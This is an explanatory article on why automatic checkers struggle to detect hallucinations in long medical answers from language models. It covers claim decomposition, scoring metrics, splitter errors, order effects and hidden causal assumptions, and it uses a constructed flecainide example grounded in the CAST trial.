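# Why hallucinations in long medical answers are hard to detect

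## What a checker of medical answers has to do

Patients, students and doctors put medical questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. These run on large language models, which write text by predicting what is likely to come next. Their answers usually run to several sentences of fluent, mostly correct prose, but some statements may be hallucinations, which may sound plausible but are false or unsupported by any authoritative source. Having a physician verify every statement would be slow and expensive, so researchers build automatic checkers that read an answer and mark the statements that are wrong.

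### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" has no agreed definition. In early work on language processing, it meant text that departs from a source document, such as a summary with a detail that the original article lacks. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the meaning then widened to include false statements about the world, and how some researchers now reserve the word for errors that a model states with confidence. Medical authors tend to use it broadly. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) applies it to content that is fabricated, unsupported, contradicted by the evidence, outdated or credited to the wrong source. According to *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), medical hallucinations differ from others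 because they use correct clinical vocabulary and apparently coherent logic, which makes them hard for a reader without expertise to recognize.

A checker's task depends heavily on whether an error contradicts a given source or is false about the world. If a patient's notes record a severe penicillin allergy and a model recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, anyone who compares the advice with the notes can see the conflict. In another of the examples that Kim, Jeong and colleagues collect, a model recommends tetracycline to a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Her notes may not contradict this, so the checker has to know enough about the drugs to see that tetracycline is wrong and that amoxicillin would have been safe and effective.

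Checking against a source is more direct. *CuraView* (2026), a system for hospital discharge summaries, looks only for statements that contradict the patient's electronic record. Its developers chose that task because the record is available for comparison.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two rules for deciding whether an answer is hallucinated. Under "reference faithfulness", an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under "factual correctness", it counts only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific detail, such as a date or a number, is untrue. If a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference omits, only the faithfulness rule flags it. Citations can lead to the same disagreement between the rules. Colson and Ballard point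 out that a true statement is still unfaithful if the article cited for it never made that statement.

Measurements of hallucination depend on whether answers are judged for factual correctness or for faithfulness to a reference. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then asked language models to label the same answers. For most combinations of labelling model and answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the instructions described factual correctness instead of faithfulness. Some of what an automatic method reports as hallucination is therefore only information that a short reference left out.

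### Why a free-text answer has no answer key

Much of the evidence that language models know medicine comes from multiple-choice questions in the style of licensing exams. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the option the examiner has marked as correct. An open-ended answer, a free-text reply of several sentences, has no such answer key. Two competent doctors can answer the same patient well and have few sentences in common, and no one could complete a list of everything a good answer might truthfully contain. *Iterative Tree Analysis for Medical Critics* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company Baichuan, attributes the difficulty of assessing long answers to the lack of a definitive set of facts.

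Whether a medical statement is true can also depend on the date and the patient. Colson and Ballard note that a recommendation may match last year's guideline but conflict with this year's, or suit most patients but be wrong for the one who asked. A checker therefore has to look for evidence itself, claim by claim, and needs some idea of which evidence to trust.

Evidence-based medicine, as David Sackett and colleagues described it in *Evidence based medicine* (1996), combines a clinician's expertise with the best external evidence. The entry on evidence-based medicine in the HTA Glossary, a dictionary of health technology assessment, adds the patient's values. Professional societies condense the research into guidelines, which are meant to fit most patients in most circumstances and do not replace clinical judgement, as Otto, Rao and colleagues (2026) write in *2026 Methodology Manual and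 Policies*, the handbook of the two main American cardiology societies. A guideline recommendation has a class, which expresses how strong it is given the balance of benefit and risk, and a level of evidence, which grades the research behind it. In the American scheme, which the *2020 APHRS/HRS expert consensus statement* reproduces, class 1 means that benefit far exceeds risk and the treatment "is recommended", class 2a that it "is reasonable", class 2b that it "may be reasonable", and class 3 that it brings no benefit or causes harm. In the European scheme that Jüni, Antoniou and colleagues set out in *2024 Revision of the level of evidence grading system*, level A usually requires at least two sufficiently large randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, while level C covers preliminary evidence such as one small trial or the consensus of experts. An answer that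 changes "may be reasonable" to "is recommended" misreports the guideline even if it names the right drug.

### Splitting, retrieving and judging

Many checkers of long answers follow a design that *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) developed for short biographies. The checker first splits the answer into claims, single statements that are each true or false and can be checked separately (decomposition). It then searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to each claim (retrieval). Finally, a language model, here called the judge, reads each claim with its passages and gives a verdict. The original instruction to the judge consisted of the passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?"

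A checker first has to split the answer into separate claims, because a whole sentence is often too coarse to judge at once. Min and colleagues found that about 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single label for any of those sentences would have been partly wrong. Colson and Ballard, who propose a way of teaching medical students to check AI answers, argue that splitting also helps because a reader who has confirmed one statement in a paragraph may otherwise trust the statements around it without checking their support.

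The verdicts then yield a score for the answer:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

An answer with twelve claims, nine of them supported, scores 0.75. A model's score is the average over the questions it answers. When Min and colleagues paid freelancers to do all this by hand, with Wikipedia as the source, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%. These are 2023 systems, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still used.

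Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but clinical advice does not. An answer with nineteen supported claims and one that gives ten times the correct dose would score 0.95. Authoritative medical sources also disagree. *Heart Failure Management in 2023*, a comparison of Canadian, European and American guidelines, reports discordant ratings that arise because the societies define their categories differently and because their panels judge differently. Min and colleagues warn against using the score where facts are nuanced or debatable, or where the texts in the source often conflict.

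The score also ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by saying less, and no improvement in the verdicts would fix this. The missing material may be a period of someone's life in a biography, or a warning in a medical answer.

Even so, *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to medicine. It checked replies to 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors respond, using a new method of splitting replies into claims and a medical library in place of Wikipedia. For each claim, the system fetched the five passages it ranked as most relevant.

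The original judge had two verdicts, and "not supported" covered both claims the source contradicts and claims it doesn't address. Huang, Li and colleagues use three verdicts, which amount to supported, refuted and unverifiable. A medical checker needs the third because a claim may be true even if the search failed to find the study behind it.

*MedHal-Loc* (2026), a test set for medical hallucination detectors, describes another kind of detector, which has a model answer the same question several times and flags the claims on which the answers disagree. This can work without a library, but it will miss an error that the model repeats every time.

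### How to tell whether a checker is any good

A checker can get a model's overall score right while being wrong about many individual claims, because false alarms and misses cancel out in the total. For each of the three systems Min and colleagues tested, the best version of their automatic checker came within two percentage points of the human score. Yet labels assigned at random came within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT, because a little under half of its claims were supported. An accurate overall score may be good enough for ranking models, but someone deciding whether to take a drug needs a correct verdict on the claim about that drug. Researchers therefore also compare verdicts with human labels claim by claim.

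Suppose a set of answers contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and a checker flags 12 as wrong.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 6 | 6 |
| Checker passes it | 4 | 84 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, here 6 of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. (The "factual precision" score used by Min and colleagues measures the model's answers, not the checker's flags.) Improving one tends to worsen the other. A checker that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, while one that flags only a single obvious error may have perfect precision but miss the other nine.

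The F1 score combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the wrong claims, this gives an F1 of 0.55. The same calculation for the right claims, where the checker passes 88 and is correct about 84, gives 0.94. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.74. With three verdicts, it would be the average of three F1 scores. It is used because it counts the rare class as heavily as the common one. A checker that passes every claim is correct on 90 of the 100, as often as the checker in the table, but its F1 for wrong claims is zero and its macro F1 is only 0.47.

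Cohen's kappa deals with the same problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The checker and the human labels agree on 90% of the claims. If the checker had scattered its 12 flags blindly, the two would still have agreed on 80.4% of them: 0.12 × 0.10 for claims that are both flagged and wrong, plus 0.88 × 0.90 for claims that are both passed and right. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

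kappa = (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.49

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and the lazy checker gets 0. Valjakka and colleagues had two people independently label 300 of the general-knowledge answers, and the two reached only 0.81, though annotators have more to disagree about in clinical prose than in trivia.

### Two difficulties and an example

In January 2025, Huang and colleagues at Baichuan gave two reasons why hallucinations in long medical answers are hard to detect with this kind of checking. First, they say the damage comes from misleading "critical claims", which are hard to split out because they are "deeply entangled" with the rest of the answer, so a splitter that looks only at the wording will miss them. Second, a search that matches the words of a claim often returns nothing precise enough to confirm or refute it. The checker then can't verify the claim without analysing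 the mechanism, the chain of biological steps by which a cause is thought to produce its effect. They propose to do this by breaking each claim into a tree of smaller ones.

This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. It leaves out the judge, which can misread a passage even when the search has found the right one. "Entangled" also covers more than one situation. A claim may be scattered over several sentences, or the text may depend on an unstated causal assumption, so there is no sentence to extract.

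A short constructed answer makes the problem concrete. It concerns flecainide, a drug that acts on the rhythm of the heart:

> You had a heart attack three months ago and your monitor shows frequent extra beats. Such beats are linked to sudden death. Flecainide suppresses them well, so starting it should lower your risk.

The example illustrates the difficulty a checker faces and is not a typical error of current models. A clinical trial showed that its conclusion is false. The error is in the inference introduced by the word "so".

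## Why claims in clinical prose are hard to separate

The flecainide answer is three sentences long. A splitter, the model that carries out the decomposition, might turn it into five claims.

| Claim | What the checker can find in a medical library |
|---|---|
| The patient had a heart attack three months ago. | Nothing, since this is the patient's own history |
| The patient's monitor shows frequent extra beats. | Nothing, for the same reason |
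| Frequent extra beats after a heart attack are linked to sudden death. | Support |
| Flecainide suppresses extra beats. | Support |
| Starting it should lower the patient's risk. | Depends on how the judge reads "it" and "risk" |

The third and fourth claims are true, and the fifth is false. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) recounts that investigators tested whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack would improve survival, and found that flecainide and a second drug, encainide, made it worse. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991).

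A checker may catch or miss the error depending on how the splitter words the fifth claim. The version above names neither the drug nor the risk, so it gives a search few useful terms. "Flecainide lowers the risk of sudden death in people with extra beats after a heart attack" would probably lead to the trial. "Flecainide helps people with frequent extra beats" could easily pass, because the drug does suppress the beats. All three versions lose the word "so", because a list of separate claims doesn't show how the claims are linked. In the answer to the patient, "so" meant that the drug lowers the risk by suppressing the beats.

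The MedScore paper, by Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, contains a real case of the same kind. Someone with a fever asked for a home remedy on Yahoo! Answers, and another user suggested a bath of lukewarm water and rubbing alcohol, which is dangerous because the body can absorb the alcohol. MedScore's splitter produced the claims that bathing in lukewarm water is a suggested method for managing a fever and that rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water. The paper counts both as valid claims, and a judge could reasonably pass both, but neither contains the advice to treat a fever with the mixture.

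Some checkers separate linked claims by design. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a checker built at the drug company Novo Nordisk that reduces an answer to triples of subject, relation and object. Its example is a sentence saying that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine, which is a risk factor for heart disease. The system splits this into one triple about the deficiency and homocysteine and another about homocysteine and heart disease, then checks each independently. Many readers would infer from the sentence that B12 deficiency leads to heart disease, but neither triple states this.

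In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases where a judge assessed a whole text correctly but made a mistake after a splitter divided it. The errors they found included lost causal, comparative and contrastive relationships.

### Seven ways a split goes wrong

Huang and colleagues sort the errors that splitters make on medical answers into seven classes. The examples below come from their paper and an earlier version of it, and some are shortened.

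| Class | What the answer conveyed | What the splitter produced |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The writer has consulted the patient's doctor | "I spoke to your doctor." |
| Hallucinated | If the tests are rare, the doctor may suggest a specialist | "The tests are rare." |
| Incomplete | People told they have low fertility may still conceive | "Individuals may still be able to conceive." |
| Wrongly structured | The patient should keep wearing the splint | "Keep the splint on." |
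| Context-dependent | Certain exercises stop controlling the pain if the patient gives them up | "If you stop doing these exercises, they won't be effective." |
| Redundant | The patient should not worry about day-to-day changes in symptoms | Three versions of the same reminder, each slightly longer |
| Omitted | Starving and laxatives are ways to lose weight fast, but unhealthy | No claim at all |

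A "hallucinated" claim here is one the splitter invented, so a checker may mark an answer down for a statement the answer never contained. An "unverifiable" claim is one that no medical library could settle, but the verdict "unverifiable" may only mean that a search failed.

Redundant claims distort the score because one fact counts several times. A wrongly structured claim, such as one phrased as an order, is harder to match because medical texts rarely give orders to the reader. Incomplete claims can hide an error entirely. For example, a judge will pass "Individuals may still be able to conceive" whatever the answer said about low fertility, because the claim is true of so many people. When Huang and colleagues checked claims against medical literature, an overly general claim matched many documents, and the judge called it true although it was false for the case in question.

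Splitting a single sentence into claims can introduce several errors. One answer told a patient that if the tests they wanted were rare or uncommon, their doctors might recommend a specialist who knew such tests better. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, given the original FActScore instructions, split this into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two claims state a condition as fact. The third drops the condition and doesn't say who "they" are.

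Two of the researchers labelled every claim that four methods extracted from 10 of the 300 answers, to see how common the errors are. FActScore's method is designed to extract the smallest possible claims. VeriScore uses a model trained to extract only claims that can be verified. MedScore gives GPT-4o-mini detailed instructions based on the seven classes, plus ten worked examples. Core is a filter that removes duplicates and claims that don't match the original sentence, and here it was applied to MedScore's output.

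| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore | MedScore with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from the 10 answers | 212 | 86 | 24 | 60 |
| Valid claims | 36 (17%) | 64 (74%) | 22 (92%) | 42 (70%) |
| Unverifiable | 79 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Context-dependent | 50 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Incomplete | 30 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Claims per answer, all 300 answers | 28.6 | 11.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Answers with no claim, all 300 | 0% | 0% | 14.67% | 0.3% |

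VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims, but it extracted only about a third as many of them as MedScore. It found no claims to check in 44 of the 300 answers, although all 300 were rewritten doctors' replies and nearly all must have contained some medical information. Core did not help, since it removed 22 of MedScore's valid claims and only 4 of the invalid ones.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly FActScore's method does on medical text in general. The 300 answers are doctors' replies that a language model rewrote, under instructions to write on the doctor's behalf with phrases such as "I spoke to your doctor". Such phrases produce many unverifiable claims, and an ordinary chatbot answer would have fewer of them. The researchers also developed MedScore's instructions on the same dataset and did the labelling themselves, with a kappa of 0.73 between the two labellers. Ten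 answers is a small sample. Still, the 50 context-dependent and 30 incomplete claims have little to do with writing on a doctor's behalf, and similar claims would appear in most conversational advice.

Other teams have had better results. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for long veterinary answers, examined 120 segments with their claims and found problems in 11, most of them minor. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores by an average of 0.006 over the whole sample. The meaning had drifted slightly in five of the 11, but the splitter had not invented or dropped information in any of them. So a splitter can handle medical prose well one segment at a time. But checking single segments can't show whether a link between two of them is missing, and the false conclusion in the flecainide answer depends on a link between sentences.

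Some evidence that models split text into claims well is weaker than it looks. For *DAHL*, a test of biomedical hallucination, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) compared the number of claims that GPT-4o and a human annotator extracted from 99 responses. They found no significant difference and concluded that the model was reliable. But two lists of the same length can contain entirely different claims. Seo and colleagues also write that the truth of a response depends partly on how its pieces interact, which a count can't measure. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) also compared the wording of claims. On general text, ChatGPT and human annotators split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims, and for those sentences the word overlap was 0.88.

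### How the split changes the score

Huang and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the claims from all 300 answers using only its own knowledge. With FActScore's claims the answers scored 32%, with MedScore's 77% and with VeriScore's 82%. The answers and the judge were the same each time. (VeriScore's figure leaves out the 44 answers in which it found no claim.)

Most of the gap comes from claims that nobody could verify, because the judge was instructed to output "False" whenever it lacked context or could not verify a claim. "I spoke to your doctor" therefore counted against the answer as much as a wrong dose would have, so a score of 32% does not mean that two thirds of the medical content was wrong.

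A more lenient judge narrows the gap. OpenBioLLM, an open model specialized in medicine, gave scores of 84%, 96% and 94% for the same three sets of claims, because it labeled most of the invalid claims true. When a third model judged the claims against passages from medical literature, the scores were 50%, 70% and 68%. VeriScore now scored slightly below MedScore, so the ranking also depends on the judge and its evidence.

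The score also depends on the splitter's prompt. Huang and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the splitter and GPT-4o as the judge, and varied only the prompt. The answers scored 44% when the splitter was given eight worked examples and no instructions, 82% with instructions and no examples, and 77% with the final combination. The researchers rejected the highest-scoring version because it often produced plausible claims that went beyond the content of the original sentence. A higher score therefore did not mean a better split, and scores from studies with different splitters are not comparable.

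### How much a claim should contain

Incomplete and context-dependent claims can be rewritten to include the missing information, so that a reader can understand them without the surrounding text. Researchers call this decontextualisation. For example, "Ice is good for this situation" can be checked once the situation is named. MedScore does this while splitting an answer into claims. Its prompt instructs the model to keep conditions from the sentence and to replace "your partner" or "this" with a general description, such as people with a certain illness. The resulting claims are slightly longer than FActScore's, averaging 13 tokens (words or parts of words) against 10.

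Rewriting claims after the split works less well. DnDScore, another method that Huang and colleagues tried on their answers, extracts small claims and then adds context to each one. DnDScore turned "Your doctor emphasized something" into a statement that the doctor responsible for the treatment emphasized something. The new claim is clearer about who the doctor is, but it can't be checked because it still doesn't say what the doctor emphasized.

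Decontextualisation can also change what a statement means. In one MedScore example, a doctor wrote that most surgeons "I know" recommend four to eight weeks away from physically demanding work after the removal of a wrist cyst. The extracted claim left out "I know", which turned one doctor's impression of some colleagues into a statement about the whole profession. The judge marked the claim false because the passages it used contained no such general recommendation. Similarly, the weight-loss answer in the table above stated that quick weight loss is never healthy, but MedScore changed this to "generally considered unhealthy".

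MedScore also turns instructions into statements that doing something "is helpful" for a condition. These statements are easier to look up, but they can lose the strength of the original recommendation. In a cardiology guideline, "is recommended" and "may be reasonable" indicate different classes of recommendation, but MedScore could turn both into "is helpful".

Leaving claims large can also cause errors, because the judge may accept a whole claim when the evidence supports only part of it. If a splitter keeps "flecainide suppresses extra beats and lowers the risk of death" in one piece, the search returns plenty of support for the first half, and the judge may pass the whole claim even though the second half is false. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this failure in a biomedical claim with three parts, where evidence supporting two of them can outweigh evidence contradicting the third. Once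 the splitter had separated the parts, the judge assessed the false one on its own and reached the correct verdict. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same tendency to accept a compound statement on partial evidence.

Hu and colleagues express the trade-off in splitting a text as a formula. A(k) is the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity k. The original text has complexity k₀, and the pieces have a lower average complexity, k₁. Each search has a chance e of bringing in misleading material. Splitting requires more searches, whose combined chance of error is E, and adds a chance D that the splitter makes a mistake.

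accuracy without splitting = A(k₀) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(k₁) × (1 − D) × (1 − E)

In a hypothetical case with e = 0.05, D = 0.08 and E = 0.10, a weak judge that assesses 60% of whole texts and 85% of the pieces correctly improves from 0.57 to 0.70 with splitting. A strong judge that assesses 85% of whole texts and 92% of the pieces correctly drops from 0.81 to 0.76, because it gains too little from the simpler pieces to make up for the added errors. Hu and colleagues did not measure D and E separately, so the formula explains a pattern but can't predict the result for a new checker.

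Their experiments fit the pattern fairly well. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. On short claims from Wikipedia, splitting with FActScore's method raised a weak judge's score from 54.8% to 56.9% and lowered a stronger judge's from 80.0% to 71.1%. In another experiment, they made texts of one to nine statements from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. For single statements, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts of nine statements, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

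Other studies also find that splitting claims often helps little. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small model for checking claims against documents, reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on specialized judges, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which deals with numerical claims, found that breaking a claim into sub-questions made verdicts worse because some of the questions drew the model towards side issues. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) adds that sub-questions can introduce unverified assumptions.

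Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each claim. Splitting improved the verdict on the whole rumour when the model got the sentences marked for each claim and a reliable label for it. When the model got the same articles for every claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdict worse. The same was true for a set of claims about COVID-19. Wrong labels on individual claims did more harm than labels that marked a claim as uncertain, which is a reason for a medical checker to keep "unverifiable" as a possible verdict.

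None of these experiments used long clinical answers, and they mostly measure whether the verdict on a whole text is right. A patient or doctor also needs to know which statement is wrong, so a medical checker has to split the answer even if its judge would be just as accurate on the undivided text. A sensible checker would judge each claim with its conditions attached, then read the whole answer to see whether the conclusions follow.

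### True statements that mislead together

Reading the whole answer is hard because statements that are all true can imply a false story through their order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from such texts. In the paper's opening example, Amy goes out with another man after her partner, Mike, has been violent and the two have separated. Told in a different order, the same facts suggest that her outing provoked the violence.

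The researchers started from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. A language model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth text in the shuffled order. In the hardest version, only 5 to 15% of event pairs had switched order. Human readers examined 200 of the misleading texts and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the overall meaning.

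An automatic evaluator then scored the honest and the misleading versions against the source. The measure was the chance that an honest text scores higher than a misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.45%, as expected, because it checks statements one at a time and every statement was true. GPT-4o-mini read the whole text at once and reached 64.23%, the best result of any existing method. Current models are much stronger and may do better, but a stronger model would not help if the method still had it check each statement separately.

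Zheng and colleagues propose a score that takes order into account. It separates events from descriptions, for which order doesn't matter:

DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (agreement in order) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct)

α is the proportion of statements that describe events. If half the statements describe events, all statements are true, and their order agreement is 60%, DoveScore gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80, while FActScore gives 1. On the test, DoveScore reached 65.25%, far above FActScore but only one percentage point better than having the same model read the whole text.

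Order can matter in medicine as well. "She took amoxicillin and developed a rash" suggests an allergy, while "she developed a rash and took amoxicillin" does not. But checking the order of events would not catch the problem with the flecainide answer, which gives the heart attack, the extra beats and the proposed treatment in the right order and misleads by implying a cause. MontageLie, which uses fictional plots, only tests implied causes that result from changing the order of events.

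*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies how truthful fragments can lead a model to a false conclusion. It describes a monitor with a stricter rule, which accepts a conclusion only if a single accurate post is enough to prove it. The conclusion that flecainide saves lives would fail under this rule, because neither the link between extra beats and sudden death nor the drug's suppression of those beats proves it.

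Much sound clinical reasoning would fail too, because doctors routinely combine several findings that prove nothing on their own. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a company study of 100 notes that a language model wrote from medical consultations, gives an idea of the scale of this problem. A judge told to flag everything the conversation did not explicitly contain marked 35.2% of the content as hallucinated, while human annotators marked 10.4%. When the judge was allowed to accept reasonable medical inferences and consult medical reference data, it marked 9.1%. Although the averages are similar, this judge and the annotators may have flagged different statements.

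### Omissions

Information can go missing at two points. The splitter may skip something that the answer contains, or the answer may never have contained it.

Huang and colleagues estimated the first kind of loss using a collection of Yahoo! answers in which annotators had marked the passages that give causes, suggestions or information. They found that 82% of VeriScore's claims were based on a marked passage, compared with 65% of MedScore's. When they penalized each answer that had a marked passage but yielded no claims, VeriScore fell to 47%, while MedScore barely changed, at 64%. Without such a penalty, an answer that yields no claims is left out of the average, even if its advice is harmful.

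Omissions never show up in the score, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Even the doctors' original replies can't be used to judge whether an answer is complete, because doctors leave things out too.

Suppose the flecainide answer stopped after "Flecainide suppresses them well". That would remove the false conclusion and leave two true medical claims, so the answer would pass. The patient would still have good reason to think the drug is a good idea, and would not learn that it raised the death rate among people who had survived a heart attack.

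## Causal assumptions the text does not state

Even without its conclusion, the flecainide answer amounts to advice to take the drug. Advice to "take X for Y" assumes that X changes Y, that it does so in patients like this one, and that Y matters to them. Few answers state these assumptions. The philosophers Russo and Williamson (2011) observe in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine* that causal claims appear throughout biomedicine but are not always explicit.

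If the splitter extracts only what the answer states, an unstated assumption never reaches the judge. If it writes the assumption out as a claim, it adds something the answer didn't contain, which Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins count as one of seven splitter errors. The added claim may also misstate the assumption. For example, "Flecainide suppresses extra beats" could imply that the drug prevents death or only that it relieves palpitations, and these claims need different evidence.

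### Four assumptions that readers fill in

Some of these hidden steps recur throughout medicine. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) discusses cases that illustrate four of them.

| Hidden step | What people observed | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Association read as cause | Women on hormone therapy had lower death rates | Hormone therapy prolongs life |
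| Surrogate outcome read as the real outcome | Certain drugs suppress extra heartbeats | These drugs prevent deaths |
| One population read as another | Hormone therapy may protect women in their fifties | It will protect a woman of 68 |
| Time order read as cause | Patients recovered after bloodletting | Bloodletting cured them |

Every statement in the middle column could appear in an answer and pass a check. The error is in inferring the right-hand column from the middle one, which readers may do even when the text doesn't prompt them to.

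The hormone case shows how hard the first step is to detect. In 1987, researchers compared the records of 2,656 women who took estrogen with those of 3,437 who did not, and found that the women who took it had lower mortality from all causes except cancer. Other studies had similar results. Estrogen also appeared to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely, which offered a plausible mechanism. Doctors prescribed the therapy widely until 2002, when a large randomized trial pointed to harm.

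Howick points out that in the earlier studies, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Estrogen is very unlikely to prevent homicide, so the two groups must have differed in other ways that affected their chances of survival. Researchers can correct only for differences they have measured, such as smoking.

Some researchers later tried to reconcile the results by arguing that hormone therapy protects the heart only in women aged 50 to 59, whereas many women in the trial were over 60. Howick notes that many experts doubt this. Even if they are right, the trial shows that the therapy is probably harmful for women over 60, so an answer could cite a real benefit for younger women and be wrong for an older woman who asked.

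### Observing a treatment and giving it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a standard notation that separates an association from an effect. P(Y given X) is the probability of Y among people who happen to have X. P(Y given do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone gave X to everybody. Advice depends on P(Y given do(X)), but medical records only show P(Y given X).

The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

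| | Patients on the drug | Deaths on the drug | Patients without it | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild illness | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| All patients | 500 | 82 (16.4%) | 500 | 46 (9.2%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet patients who take it die almost twice as often as those who don't. The reason is that 80% of the patients on the drug are severely ill, compared with 20% of the others. To find the effect of the drug, one has to apply the death rates to the same mix of patients, which here is half severe and half mild:

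P(death given drug) = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 16.4%

P(death given do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 11%

P(death given do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 17%

Giving the drug to everyone would prevent 60 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with giving it to no one. In general terms, if S is the severity of the illness, the calculation is:

P(Y given do(X)) = sum over each level s of P(Y given X and S = s) × P(S = s)

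The formula works only if severity is the sole confounder, meaning the one thing that influences both who gets the drug and who dies. If doctors also avoided the drug in frail patients and left no record of it, the result would still be wrong. A randomized trial avoids this problem because random assignment makes severity, frailty and everything else about equally common in both groups if the groups are large.

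"Patients on the drug had nearly twice the death rate" is true of this hospital, but a judge that compared it with the claim "the drug lowers the risk of death" would probably mark the claim as refuted, wrongly. The hormone studies would have misled it in the other direction, because the healthier women took the treatment. If a search returns only correlations, the judge may have no way of telling in which direction they mislead.

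### The trial behind the flecainide example

In this notation, the evidence in the flecainide answer is that P(death given extra beats) is high. But the advice requires that, in people with such beats, P(death given do(flecainide)) is lower than P(death given do(no flecainide)).

Doctors once made the same assumption about drugs for abnormal heart rhythms. In the 1970s they found that the anaesthetic lidocaine suppressed these rhythms. According to an article in the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of testing treatments, it then seemed obvious that such drugs would prevent early deaths after a heart attack. Small trials could not expose the mistake because they measured heart rhythm and not deaths. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes abnormal rhythms as an independent predictor of cardiac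 death, which means that the association remained after researchers allowed for how well the heart pumped. But the investigators' own *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged that no one knew whether drug treatment reduced the risk.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms from them or none. Their ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that is pumped out with each beat, could be at most 0.55 in the first 90 days after the heart attack and at most 0.40 after that.

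Before the main trial, patients took the drugs openly while doctors looked for one that worked. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%, went on to the main trial. They were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. So the trial tested the drugs in the patients whose heart rhythm had responded best to them.

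The investigators stopped the flecainide and encainide arms early. Echt and colleagues break down the 89 deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Flecainide or encainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

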